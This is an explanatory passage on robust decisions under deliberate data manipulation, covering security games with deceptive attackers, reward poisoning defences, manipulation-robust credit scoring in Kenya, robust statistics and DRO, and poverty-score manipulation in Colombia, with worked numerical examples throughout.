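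In the two-target game, an attacker who pretends to gain 1 would then have to attack each target half the time. This reduces his expected gain from lying from 3/2 to 1, but he still lies because honesty gives him only 3/4. The randomisation also lowers her payoff when he is honest. Against an honest attacker with a gain of 3, she gets −0.253 when φ is 10, almost as much as without randomisation, but only −0.44 when φ is 1. In the random games that included the zero-sum type, the heuristic usually did better than the plug-in decision and worse than the best policy.

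All these policies depend on the defender keeping her word. Once an attacker has honestly revealed a gain of 3, the defender would do better to abandon (2/3, 1/3) and guard A three-quarters of the time. If the attacker expects her to do that, he has a reason to lie again.

### Learning slowly on purpose

Delaying the defender's use of new information is one way to make the commitment believable. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) imagine a third party that passes the follower's actions on to the leader (here, the defender) only after D rounds. A follower who misleads the leader today must therefore wait D rounds to benefit.

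This discourages deception if he cares less about later rounds than earlier ones. Suppose he values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, where γ is below 1, for instance because he might not be around to collect it. If his payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything he could gain from round D onwards is worth at most

γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + … = γᴰ/(1 − γ).

The follower will never give up more than this amount in a single round to mislead the leader. With γ at 0.9, a delay of 51 rounds brings the amount below 0.05. With γ at 0.99, the required delay is 757 rounds, or more than 14 years at one attack a week. The method therefore works against impatient followers but is impractical against very patient ones.

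The attacker in the two-target game can gain up to 3 per round, so with γ at 0.9 and a delay of 51 rounds he will sacrifice at most about 0.14 to mislead the defender. To pass for someone who gains 1 at A, he would have to attack B when she guards A 60% of the time. He would lose 0.6 by doing this, so he doesn't. He might still mislead her when she guards A between about 71% and 79% of the time, because the two targets are then almost equally attractive to him. If she stays seven percentage points below the coverage at which he appears to switch, she loses between 0.29 and 0.35 per attack, compared with 1/2 when he deceives her completely.

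The leader's learning method must tolerate these remaining false answers. In a security game, they occur at the boundary where the attack moves from one target to another, which is where a wrong answer does the most harm. For each target, earlier methods ran a separate search for the best coverage that attracts an attack to it. Haghtalab and colleagues show that these searches all have the same solution if the defender never uses more coverage than she needs. Their algorithm, Clinch, therefore has to find only one point and can approach it from a safe direction. The number of tests it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets, whereas for the best earlier method it grew with the cube of the number of targets.

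If the follower is honest, the delay gains the defender nothing. If she ran ten tests in succession and waited 51 rounds for each answer, she would need 510 rounds instead of ten, or nearly ten years of weekly attacks. Clinch wastes fewer rounds by working in batches, so that the follower's patience adds to the defender's total loss instead of multiplying it. That loss, measured against always playing the best commitment, otherwise grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The main version requires her to know γ. If she doesn't, she can run several copies of the algorithm with longer and longer delays, but the guarantee is weaker.

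### Working backwards from distorted evidence

Sometimes someone has already manipulated the data when the defender starts to plan. She may still be able to work out what the original data looked like if she knows what the manipulator wanted and how much he could change. Discarding unusual observations would not be enough, because the false data may look ordinary.

Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, study a defender who knows a group of attackers' payoffs but must estimate their rationality. She assumes that they follow the quantal response model, in which the probability of attacking target i is proportional to exp(λUᵢ), where Uᵢ is an attacker's expected utility there. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they choose the best target more reliably. One of the attackers is fully rational and chooses his attacks to make her learn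 a false λ. Unlike the manipulator in Gan and colleagues' model, he stops distorting his attacks once she has fixed her coverage.

Suppose rangers have recorded 100 attacks on two sites, worth 1 and 0 to the poachers at the current coverage. Ninety come from ordinary poachers with a true λ of 1, who choose the better site 73% of the time, and ten come from the deceptive poacher. The rangers estimate λ at 0.65 if he makes all ten attacks on the worse site, and at 1.14 if he makes them all on the better site. By attacking both sites he can produce any value in between, but nothing outside that range, because he cannot remove the other poachers' attacks.

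The defender can reverse this reasoning. If she estimates 0.65 and knows that the poacher wants the lowest possible estimate, she can infer that he made all his attacks on the worse site and that the true λ is 1. If he wants her to estimate exactly 0.8, he can achieve that for any true λ between about 0.64 and 1.19, so she can recover only that range. Butler and colleagues prove that the possible true values always form an interval whose ends rise with the estimate, so a computer can find each end by repeated halving. The defender then chooses the coverage with the best worst case over that interval, while allowing for a rational attacker who will attack his favourite target.

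When there are few attacks, chance also affects the estimate. The researchers handle this by repeating the search with many sets of simulated random outcomes and taking the smallest interval that covers all the results. They tested the method on more than 200 random games per setting, with 50 honest attacks at each of five coverages. A defender using the method did significantly better than one who took the data at face value, and the deceptive attacker did worse. The defender's advantage grew with the deceptive attacker's share of the attacks.

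This result depends on her knowing that share and on his expecting her to be naive. If he realises that she is correcting for his lies, he may choose different ones, and the interval may then miss the true value. The correction also has a drawback when nobody is lying. If all 100 attacks in the example are honest and the rangers correctly estimate λ at 1, a ranger who believes that ten of the attacks are deceptive might have to plan for any λ from 0.85 to 1.47, and she would use part of her coverage against a rational attacker who doesn't exist.

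Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) apply similar reasoning to altered rewards in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning uses the rewards from earlier decisions to find good ones. In their model, an attacker changes the recorded rewards as little as possible to make his chosen course of action look best by a certain margin. The learner, who sees only the altered rewards, considers every set of original rewards that this attack could have turned into them and chooses the decision with the best worst-case result.

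A one-step example shows how knowing the form of the attack helps. A firm's records value supplier 1 at 6 and supplier 2 at 5, and the firm suspects an attack designed to make supplier 1 look better than supplier 2 by exactly 1. If the attacker keeps the sum of the squared changes as small as possible, he raises one value and lowers the other by the same amount. The true values could be 6 and 5, 5 and 6, or 4 and 7, for example, but they always add up to 11. The firm can guarantee an average value of 5.5 by splitting its orders equally, whereas relying on supplier 1 could bring 4 or less.

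If the records are honest, the firm gives up half a unit by splitting its orders. A recorded gap of 1.5 would have cleared supplier 1, since this attacker never changes the records more than he has to. An attacker who knew the firm's reasoning could make the gap slightly larger than necessary, and the firm would then trust the false records completely. Banihashem and colleagues also consider an unknown margin, but their guarantees still assume an attacker who makes the smallest change that achieves his aim.

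### Anticipating manipulation by phone users in Kenya

People who manipulate a decision rule may just want a loan or a benefit, and often mean its designer no harm. Many lenders in Kenya use a statistical model of applicants' phone records to decide how much to lend, and borrowers have learned to change their phone use to suit it. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) cite a fraudster who worked out one lender's rules with 30 SIM cards and took $30,000 in a day. They designed a rule that accounts for such behaviour in advance and tested it on real people.

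In their model, each person has a natural behaviour and a cost of departing from it that rises with the square of the change. If a rule pays β for each unit of some behaviour, a person with cost parameter c increases it by β/c. When costs are the same for everyone, all behaviour shifts by the same amount, and a flat deduction corrects the predictions. Accuracy suffers when costs differ, because people who can manipulate their behaviour more easily look more deserving than they are.

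Suppose an aid agency wants to pay each household an amount equal to its natural phone-use score, meaning the score it would have without manipulation. Natural scores have a variance of 1. Half the households can't change their scores. The other half have a c of 0.5, so they raise their scores by 2 points for each unit of money the agency pays per point.

| Rule | Mean squared error if nobody manipulates | Mean squared error if half do |
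|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 per point | 0 | 2 |
| Pay 0.59 per point and deduct a flat 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The second rule is the best linear rule when half the households manipulate. Paying less per point weakens the incentive to manipulate and reduces the effect of any manipulation that remains. But if everyone is honest, the second rule makes errors that the simpler rule avoids.

Björkegren and colleagues found a much larger contrast in a simulation with three behaviours, which they designed to show how badly a standard rule can fail. The standard rule, ordinary least squares, had a squared error of 0.25 on honest data but about 4,200 once people responded to the rule. The robust rule's error was 7.27 on honest data and 6.86 under manipulation. When the standard rule was retrained on each new round of manipulated data, it alternated between relying heavily on the easily manipulated behaviour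 and nearly ignoring it, and its error stayed above 1,000.

To design a robust rule, an analyst must estimate what manipulation costs people, and the estimate may be wrong. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) simulated an analyst who assumed costs twice their true size and ignored the interactions between behaviours. The robust rule's error rose from 1.9 with the correct costs to 10.8, compared with almost 4,000 for ordinary least squares.

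For the field experiment, the team built a smartphone app with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and enrolled 1,557 adults. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. Each week it offered participants one of three kinds of "challenge" with a cash reward.

- In control weeks, the reward did not depend on phone use, so the researchers could observe people's natural behaviour.
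- Simple challenges paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to a limit of 250. The responses showed how costly each behaviour was to change.
- Complex challenges offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that the participant had a high income. These tested the finished rules.

Outgoing calls and messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. People found it harder to change the variability of their call lengths than the average length. People who called themselves tech-savvy manipulated more easily, but most of the differences between people had no observable explanation. A rule cannot correct for differences that the analyst can't observe, so it has to give less weight to the behaviours those differences affect.

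The comparison rule was LASSO, a standard regression that drops weak predictors but assumes that behaviour will stay the same. The robust rules were more accurate on average when participants had an incentive to manipulate. The researchers also varied how much they told participants about the rule. Revealing its details reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% and that of the robust rules by 9.3%, so anticipating manipulation removed about 59% of the loss from disclosure. This estimate has a standard error of 18.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from about a fifth to nearly all of the loss. In the 2020 version, the loss for the robust rules was about 8%.

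The experiment is stronger evidence than the simulated security games because the participants were real people who found their own ways to respond. The rewards were also realistic, since average weekly payouts were about the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time. But financial regulations prevented the team from making loans, so the rules predicted traits such as income and intelligence instead of repayment. The method also assumes that manipulation doesn't change the outcome the rule predicts. This assumption would fail if, for example, a borrower saved more to impress the lender and became more likely to repay.

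The team could measure the costs of manipulation because participants agreed to take part and had little reason to hide what they could do. A ranger can't pay poachers to reveal their preferences in the same way. A borrower who expected the results to shape future lending rules might also hold back during the simple challenges. The analyst would then overestimate the cost of manipulation and design a rule that is too easy to exploit.

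## Matching the robust method to the source of error

A lender can redesign its rule before borrowers respond to it, but a decision maker who receives finished records can no longer influence what went into them, so she has to decide how far to trust them.

Suppose a hotel offers the florist a fixed daily fee for supplying as many bouquets as it asks for, up to 100. Each bouquet costs her $1. The hotel's demand on five earlier days was 10, 10, 10, 10 and 100. She should accept if the fee is higher than her average daily cost, which she could estimate in three ways.

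- If she discards the 100 as an error, the average is 10.
- If she takes the records as they are, the average is 28.
- If she suspects that they understate demand, she can move a tenth of the probability from 10 to 100. Demand is then 100 on 30% of days instead of 20%, and the average is 37.

To leave sampling error aside, suppose she has many thousands of records in the same proportions. If they are all genuine, the correct average is 28. If a rival who wants her to refuse the contract planted every 100 in place of a 10, the correct average is 10. If the hotel, which wants her to accept a low fee, changed a tenth of all the records from 100 to 10, the correct average is 37. The table shows her decision loss per day for two possible fees.

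| Fee | What happened to the records | True average cost | Loss if she estimates 10 | Loss if she estimates 28 | Loss if she estimates 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | nothing | $28 | $8 | 0 | 0 |
| $20 | rival planted the 100s | $10 | 0 | $10 | $10 |
| $20 | hotel hid busy days | $37 | $17 | 0 | 0 |
| $30 | nothing | $28 | 0 | 0 | $2 |
| $30 | rival planted the 100s | $10 | 0 | 0 | $20 |
| $30 | hotel hid busy days | $37 | $7 | $7 | 0 |

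With the estimate of 10, all her losses come from accepting contracts that cost more than they pay, while with 37 they all come from refusing profitable ones.

### Before or after the decision

For Blanchet and colleagues, the choice between caution and correction depends on when the data and reality come apart. If conditions may change after the decision, an opponent (or bad luck) can still respond to whatever the decision maker does. DRO therefore assumes the worst. In terms of costs, it solves

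minₓ max E_P[cost(x; ξ)] over every distribution P in 𝒫.

If someone has contaminated the data beforehand, he had to act without seeing her decision, and the genuine records are still there among the false ones. Robust statistics tries to recover them. Blanchet and colleagues describe this as solving

minₓ min E_Q[cost(x; ξ)] over every distribution Q in ℛ,

where ℛ, the *rectification set*, contains the distributions that the data might have had before the contamination. The decision maker picks the correction and the decision that fit together best, which makes this approach optimistic.

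The min-max and min-min problems can use the same set of distributions. Suppose the florist predicts the hotel's demand ξ with a single number x, and her loss is (x − ξ)². The set contains every distribution she can reach by moving up to a fifth of the probability. In the min-max problem, an opponent moves it after seeing x. For any x below 50, he raises her expected loss most by moving a fifth from 10 to 100, so her best prediction is 46. In the min-min problem, she moves the probability herself to get the best fit, so she shifts everything at 100 to 10 and predicts 10. If only a tenth can move, the best predictions are 37 for min-max and 20 for min-min.

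The min-min approach also leads to some familiar statistics, including the median. Blanchet and colleagues cite a result by Jiang and Xie, who give each of n records ξᵢ a weight ωᵢ and choose x and the weights together to minimise the sum of ωᵢ(x − ξᵢ)², with the sum of 1/ωᵢ fixed at n². For any x, the best weights are inversely proportional to the distance between x and each record, so distant records count for less. With these weights, the objective becomes the squared average distance from x to the records, which the median minimises.

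Optimism makes the computation harder. When the objective being minimised is convex in x, its worst case over a set of distributions is also convex, but its best case usually isn't. A solver can then stop at a correction that is only locally optimal.

### Errors that more records cannot remove

Statisticians describe contamination with models of what the opponent can do. In Huber's model, from 1964, the records come from the distribution

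(1 − ε)P + εH,

where P is the true distribution, H is an arbitrary false one and ε is the share of false records. The opponent can add false records but cannot choose which genuine ones to remove. The rival's planted 100s fit this model with ε = 0.2. The hotel's deception does not fit it with ε = 0.1, because demand was really 100 on 30% of days. At least 27% of the records would then still show 100, and only 20% do.

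A second model allows any change that moves at most a share ε of the probability, which covers the hotel's deception. The strongest opponent inspects the drawn sample and then replaces any records he chooses, up to a share ε. Li and colleagues design their method to withstand this opponent.

One measure of an estimator's resistance is its *breakdown point*, the smallest share of false records that can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. For the average of n records it is 1/n, because a single huge number is enough. For the median it is about one half, so with five records an opponent would need to falsify three.

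An estimator can be noticeably wrong long before it breaks down. At the florist's first shop, demand is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Suppose someone adds false records of 1,000 bouquets until they make up a tenth of the total. The average rises to 190, while the median rises only to about 102.8. With 10,000 records, the sampling error of the median is only about 0.3 bouquets, but collecting more records does not remove the 2.8-bouquet bias if a tenth of them are still false.

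No other estimator could remove this kind of error completely. Suppose the florist knows only that up to a fifth of the hotel's records are false and that Huber's model applies. True demand may have been 10 every day, or it may have been 100 on as many as a quarter of days and 10 on the rest, for an average of 32.5. Both cases can produce the same records, so her safest estimate is halfway between, 21.25, which could still be wrong by 11.25.

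Blanchet and colleagues report a general result of this form by Chen and others. Apart from constant factors, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is the larger of two quantities: the smallest guaranteed error with clean data, and the largest difference between true parameters that contamination can hide. Only the first shrinks as records accumulate.

They also describe a min-min estimator that achieves the best possible rate when the clean data have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For the mean of d quantities, its error is with high probability at most a constant times

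σ(ε√log(1/ε) + √(d/n)),

where σ measures the spread of the clean data. The full bound also has a term for the chosen level of confidence, which shrinks with n like the second term.

Simpler methods can become much less accurate as the number of quantities grows. If the florist tracked 100 products and took the median for each one separately, the error due to contamination could be around ten times as large as with the best method. *Tukey's median*, which treats all the quantities together, avoids this but takes impractically long to compute when there are many. More recent algorithms discard suspicious records in rounds. They require the genuine data to be *stable*, meaning that discarding any small share of them barely changes their mean or spread. If the hotel's 100s are genuine, its records are far from stable, because discarding the 100s, which make up a fifth of the records, cuts the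 average from 28 to 10.

### An upper limit on cost

If an estimate could be wrong in either direction, the florist can't tell from it how much the contract might cost her. In *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, Bennouna and Van Parys (2022) look for a cost figure that is very unlikely to be below the true expected cost, whichever decision she makes. They start with three separate methods.

- For sampling error, take the worst distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the records is at most r. This changes the frequency of each outcome by about as much as chance could plausibly have done.
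- For noise of limited size, replace each record with the most expensive value it could really have had, and take the average.
- For false records, replace the cheapest share α of the records with the most expensive possible outcome.

They call the last problem misspecification, although it concerns false records rather than a model of the wrong form. With α = 0.1, this method gives the florist her figure of 37.

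The table applies each method to the hotel contract. The noise is an error of up to 2 bouquets in each record, and demand still cannot exceed 100. We choose r so that exp(−rn), an approximate upper bound on the chance of underestimating the cost, is 5%.

| Protection against | Limit from 500 records | Limit from 5,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | $28.0 | $28.0 |
| sampling error | $32.1 | $29.3 |
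| noise of up to 2 bouquets | $29.6 | $29.6 |
| a tenth of the records being false | $37.0 | $37.0 |
| all three | $42.9 | $39.8 |

Ten times as much data greatly reduces the allowance for sampling error but leaves the other two allowances unchanged. The allowance for false records depends heavily on the most expensive possible outcome. If the hotel could ask for up to 1,000 bouquets, the limit of $37 would rise to $127, and if there were no maximum order, there would be no limit.

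### What each distance misses

The Kullback–Leibler method can fail when the records contain even a little noise. Suppose the hotel's clerk always wrote 10 when demand was 12. The true average cost is then $29.60, but with 5,000 records the method gives an upper limit of $29.30. The limit was high enough with 500 records only because the allowance for sampling error happened to cover the clerk's mistake. That allowance shrinks as the number of records grows, and eventually becomes too small to cover the mistake.

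The Kullback–Leibler divergence ignores how close two outcomes are, so a set based on it can make a demand of 10 less frequent but cannot move every 10 to 12, or even to 10.001. This matters much less when the records are accurate. Bennouna and Van Parys note that the limit on cost then holds with high probability even if the true distribution is continuous and therefore outside the set. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn had objected that the set excludes such distributions.

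A Wasserstein set handles the clerk example well, because moving every 10 to 12 is a small change. For many cost functions, the worst case over such a set equals the worst case when the records contain errors of a limited average size. Sampling error, by contrast, increases with how much the outcomes vary.

Suppose a second hotel asked for exactly 30 bouquets on each of 500 recorded days, and its demand also cannot exceed 100. A Wasserstein radius of about 4.1 bouquets gives the first hotel the same limit of $32.10 as the Kullback–Leibler method. If the florist uses that radius for both hotels, the second hotel's limit rises to $34.10, although its records show no variation. The Kullback–Leibler method adds only about 40 cents to the second hotel's cost, in case demand occasionally reaches 100 on days she hasn't seen. If both hotels pay the same fee, switching from the Wasserstein limits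 to the Kullback–Leibler limits changes the preferred hotel from the erratic first one to the steady second one.

### Combining the three protections

Bennouna and Van Parys combine the protections by working backwards through the steps that produced the data. In their main model, a clean sample is drawn at random from the true distribution, and an opponent then adds limited noise and replaces some records.

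1. Find every clean sample that the opponent could have turned into the observed records, by moving at most a share α of them further than the noise allows.
2. For each such sample, find every distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence r of it.
3. Choose the decision with the lowest worst-case expected cost over all these distributions.

For a given decision, the calculation needs only two steps. The florist first replaces a tenth of the records with 100s and raises the remaining 10s to 12, which gives an average of $38.40. She then applies the Kullback–Leibler method to the altered records, which gives a limit of $42.90 when there are 500 of them. Finding the best decision is about as hard as it is when protecting against noise alone.

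With n records, the probability that the true expected cost of any available decision exceeds its limit is at most exp(−rn + C). Bennouna and Van Parys also prove that any other method with this guarantee must predict at least as high a cost for every decision, so their method is no more cautious than the guarantee requires.

The constant C does not depend on how many decisions are available, which is useful when there are too many to list. But it depends on how many small regions are needed to cover all possible outcomes, and that number grows very quickly with the number of uncertain quantities. The guarantee could therefore be of little use to an investor with many assets and little historical data.

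The method also depends on whether the corruption comes before or after the sampling. An opponent who alters the source of the data before the sample is drawn cannot tailor the changes to the sampled records. In that case, the method undoes the sampling first and the corruption second. For this weaker opponent, the paper proves a guarantee only for each decision separately and in the limit of large samples.

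### Results on real stock returns

Bennouna and Van Parys tested the method by choosing portfolios from 100 S&P 500 stocks, using returns over rolling 30-day periods. They ran ten trials, each with 90 trading days of training data and 60 days of test data. They chose among 2,000 parameter settings for each method by training on the first 80% of the training days and picking the setting with the highest return on the rest. They then retrained the method with that setting on all 90 days.

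| Method | Average return | Average of the worst fifth of returns | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | +0.95% | −11.66% | 10.41% |
| Mean and conditional value-at-risk | +0.15% | −11.53% | 9.53% |
| Wasserstein | −0.08% | −11.26% | 9.25% |
| Mean and variance | −0.77% | −12.57% | 9.56% |
| Kullback–Leibler | −1.09% | −14.02% | 10.40% |

The combined method had the highest average return but also the highest standard deviation, and two methods did better in the worst fifth of cases. Bennouna and Van Parys judge its overall balance of risk and return to be better. However, successive trials began only 30 trading days apart, so their test periods overlapped. The trials covered only about eleven separate 30-day spans in total, so differences of one or two percentage points could easily be luck. Picking the best of 2,000 settings on 18 days of data also risks the optimizer's curse,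 though this affects every method in the table.

In a second comparison, the researchers plotted the risk and return of all 2,000 settings of each method over a single test period at the end of 2022. The combined method gave better trade-offs between risk and return almost throughout. But this comparison picks the best settings in hindsight, which favours a more flexible method, and the combined method is more flexible because it includes the Kullback–Leibler method as a special case. Nobody had deliberately corrupted the stock data, so neither test shows how well the combined method withstands false records.

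### The dispute over extreme records

When some records are suspicious, robust statistics gives less weight to the high-loss extremes, while the combined method gives them more. Bennouna and Van Parys acknowledge this conflict but argue that looking for outliers is sound only if the decision maker can assume something about the true distribution, such as normality or a limited variance. They make no such assumption.

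One side also wants a limit on cost, while the other wants an estimate. A limit has to allow for records that hide expensive days, so an optimistic correction cannot provide one. An estimate should be close to the truth, so errors in either direction matter. But this difference in aims explains only part of the conflict, as the hotel contract shows. Suppose the florist knows that at most a fifth of the records are false, and that these may be wrong in any direction.

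| What she knows about true demand | Possible true averages | Lowest safe limit on cost | Estimate with the smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is between 0 and 100 | 8 to 46 | $46 | 27 |
| its standard deviation is also at most 5 | 8 to 12.5 | $12.50 | 10.25 |

In the top row, neither aim justifies discarding the 100s. Even if she only wants an accurate estimate, she should choose 27, almost the plain average, because an estimate of 10 could be wrong by 36. In the bottom row, she ignores the 100s almost completely under either aim, and the safe limit is then far below the plain average of the records.

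The choice between a limit and an estimate therefore matters less here than what she can assume about genuine demand. She has to base that assumption on something other than the suspicious records, such as the number of rooms in the hotel or the experience of its previous supplier.

This also weakens the argument from timing. Blanchet and colleagues are right that an opponent who has already acted leaves genuine evidence behind. But the hotel had also finished tampering before the florist saw the records, and if she discards the 100s, she loses the best evidence of its busy days. Besides the timing, their theorem for the min-min estimator requires every distribution in the rectification set to have a mean that changes little when a small share of the probability is removed.

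### Correcting the past while guarding against the future

A decision maker may face both contaminated records and conditions that change later. One approach is to cover both with a single set, which allows some of the probability to move anywhere and the rest to move a short distance. Li and colleagues identify a flaw in an earlier method of this kind, by Nietert and others. As the allowance for later change shrinks to zero, the method becomes a form of conditional value-at-risk instead of ordinary robust statistics, so it discards the records with the lowest costs and keeps those with the highest. If a fifth of the hotel's records were suspect, it would drop the lowest fifth and keep the 100s the rival had planted, giving an average of 32.5.

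They propose two tests for any combined method: it should reduce to standard estimation from contaminated data when conditions cannot change, and to standard DRO when the data are clean. Bennouna and Van Parys's method fails the first test, since it still gives the florist a figure of 37 when she allows only for false records. A limit on cost requires that figure without further assumptions, but it isn't an attempt to recover the clean data.

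Li and colleagues keep the two problems separate. For the hotel contract, this would mean estimating past demand at 10 bouquets, then adding, say, 3 in case average demand rises by that much before the contract starts. The allowance applies to the corrected estimate, so it doesn't magnify the effect of the planted records.

Their method covers prediction problems in which a weight vector w turns a list of features into a single score, as in logistic regression and some forms of linear regression. The loss must be convex in the score and change by at most ζ per unit of it. If the features may later shift by an average distance of up to ρ, the min-max problem then becomes

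minimise (average loss on the clean distribution) + ρζ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is a measure of the length of w. The penalty takes care of the later shift, and the search for a worst distribution disappears. What remains is to calculate the average loss on clean data that nobody has.

The algorithm does this by alternating between two updates. One adjusts a multiplier for each record, which reflects how strongly that record should influence w. The other adjusts w using the average of the feature vectors, each scaled by its multiplier. A few false records could shift that average arbitrarily far, so the algorithm replaces it with a robust estimate of the mean. False records can still distort their own multipliers, but these have a fixed maximum size, and the robust estimate limits their effect on w.

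Suppose an opponent inspects the sample and replaces a share ε of it with whatever he likes. If the clean features have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, and the sample size is at least roughly d/ε for d features, the solution is very likely to be within a constant times

‖w*‖σζ√ε

of the best achievable worst-case loss, where w* is the best weight vector. The bound does not grow with the number of features, apart from any effect on ‖w*‖, but it also doesn't shrink as more data arrive. To halve it, the share of false records must fall to a quarter.

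The method doesn't need to assume that extreme values are false, but its bound also weakens as the standard deviation of genuine demand, σ, grows. Discarding a share ε of genuine records can change their average by at most σ√(ε/(1 − ε)). If the hotel's 100s are genuine, the standard deviation is 36, and discarding a fifth of the records could cause an error of up to 18, the same error the florist makes by estimating 10 instead of 28. With a standard deviation of 5, the error could be no more than 2.5.

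### Anticipating altered labels

In machine learning, a *label* is the true value that a model learns to predict. *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) describes work by Johnson-Yu and others on adversarial label drift, in which an opponent changes the labels. They treat the learning problem as a Stackelberg game, derive bounds on the quality of the resulting decisions, and propose training methods that anticipate the change.

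Whether anticipating an opponent can help depends on the costs of the decision. Suppose a model predicts that the florist will sell 100 bouquets, but an opponent can move actual demand up or down by as much as 10 after she orders. If a bouquet costs $5 and sells for $10, ordering one too many costs her as much as ordering one too few. Ordering 100 limits her loss to $50, and any other order makes the worst case worse, so she gains nothing by anticipating him.

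If a bouquet costs $1, a missing one costs her $9 in lost profit, but a surplus one costs only $1.

| Order | Loss if demand falls to 90 | Loss if it stays at 100 | Loss if it rises to 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 | 0 | $90 |
| 108 | $18 | $8 | $18 |
| 110 | $20 | $10 | 0 |

Ordering 108 cuts her worst loss from $90 to $18, but costs her $8 if the opponent does nothing. She has to choose the order for which his most harmful response does the least damage. If she guessed that he would raise demand and ordered 110, he would lower it instead.

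Farhat studied a related attack, in which an opponent slightly alters the inputs to a trained model. He compared ten decision-focused methods with ordinary training for accuracy, using shortest-path, portfolio and item-selection problems. He proposes that a model withstands such attacks best when its predictions both lead to good decisions and are close to the true values. The predictions of the smuggler's model in Hartmann and Naghizadeh's example led to good decisions but were not close to the true values.

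## Telling the sources apart in data

The hotel's records could look the same whether demand really was 100 on some days, a rival planted those figures, or the hotel hid other busy days. To find out which happened, the florist would need more evidence, such as a second count or records from a time when nobody had a reason to lie. The table lists the usual signs of each source of error. A *residual* is a recorded value minus the model's prediction.

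| Source | Usual signs | Test | When the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | repeated measurements disagree, and the error of their average falls as 1/√n | measure again, and compare samples of different sizes | every measurement shares the same error |
| Wrong model | the error levels off, residuals follow a pattern, or predictions fail in new conditions | plot the residuals, and predict unfamiliar cases | the error has a form that the model can fit |
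| Manipulation | reports change when the stakes or the decision rule change | compare reports from before and after the change | the manipulator behaves consistently throughout |

### A learning curve that levels off

At the florist's first shop, daily demand has a standard deviation of 20. Suppose her assistant fails to record two customers every day. The average of n days of records then has a constant bias of 2 as well as sampling error, and its mean squared error is

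400/n + 2².

| Days of records | Typical error if the records are accurate | Typical error with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 6,400 | 0.25 | 2.0 |

Typical error here is the square root of the mean squared error. If an audit later gives her the true average, she can separate sampling error from bias by drawing many samples of 25 and 100 days from her old records. The mean squared errors are 20 at 25 days and 8 at 100. Sampling error contributes four times as much to the mean squared error at 25 days as at 100, so the difference of 12 is three-quarters of its contribution at 25 days. That contribution is therefore 16, and the remaining 4 is the square of the bias.

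Without the audit, she can only compare her samples with one another. The bias is the same in all of them, so the differences between them shrink just as they would with accurate records.

She could also check her forecasts against new days that someone else counts accurately. The average squared error would level off at 404, instead of 400 without the bias, and she would need about 80,000 days to tell those apart reliably. The average signed error is a better test, because about 400 days are enough to show that it differs from zero. Even then, she would know only that a bias exists, not whether the assistant is careless or is pocketing the money from two sales a day.

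### Patterns in the residuals

At the stadium shop, the florist assumed normally distributed demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 40. If her model were right, demand would be within 20 bouquets of the mean on 38% of days, and the chance of seeing no such day in the first ten would be less than 1%. Demand is never that close to the mean. The residuals are also +40 on every match day and −40 on every other day, so they can be predicted from a fixture list.

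Her model also fails in new conditions. When the season ends, demand is 60 every day, but she still expects an average of 100. This failure could also mean the world has changed, for example because a competitor has opened next door. She can check by adding the fixture list to her model. If the new model predicts the summer correctly, the old one was missing a variable.

Some errors leave no pattern in the residuals. Suppose a fertiliser seller gets hold of the farmer's records and adds $1 to the value of each harvest for every kilogram of fertiliser recorded. The fitted slope rises from $2.40 to $3.40, but each prediction rises by as much as the recorded value, so the residuals stay the same. The same happens whenever someone adds amounts that the linear model could fit exactly. Noise can be just as hard to detect. If the true doses and the scale's errors are both normally distributed, the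 fitted line is too flat but the residuals look random, so the farmer needs a second weighing to discover the problem.

### The poverty score in Colombia

People who gain from a decision may start to change what they report once they learn how their reports affect it. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) found this in Colombia's Census of the Poor. Local officials interviewed households, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The data come from interviews between 1994 and 2003 and cover about 18 million people.

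The central government gave local officials the formula sometime after July 1997. Before then, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and officials held more interviews around local elections, but the distribution of scores had no break at 47. From 1998, the number of people at each score dropped sharply just above 47. The table gives the estimated size of this drop, measured from graphs of the percentage of people at each score.

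| Year of interview | Drop at the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1994 to 1997 | 0.02 to 0.08, not significantly different from zero |
| 1998 | 0.87 |
| 1999 | 1.21 |
| 2000 | 1.42 |
| 2001 | 1.68 |
| 2002 | 1.57 |
| 2003 | 1.55 |

When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most of the scores matched. Whoever lowered the scores had mostly changed the answers rather than the calculation, so the researchers looked for families in the same municipality and month with identical values on all four components of the score. They flagged about 415,000 people where such repeats were most common. Of these, 91% were interviewed after 1997, and 97% had scores below 47, compared with half of the people in a 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded a score of 31 for about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day.

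The figure of 415,000 depends on how many repeats count as suspicious. Camacho and Conover compared the scores with survey data and estimated that roughly three million people had their scores changed, about a third of the number who should have been eligible according to the surveys.

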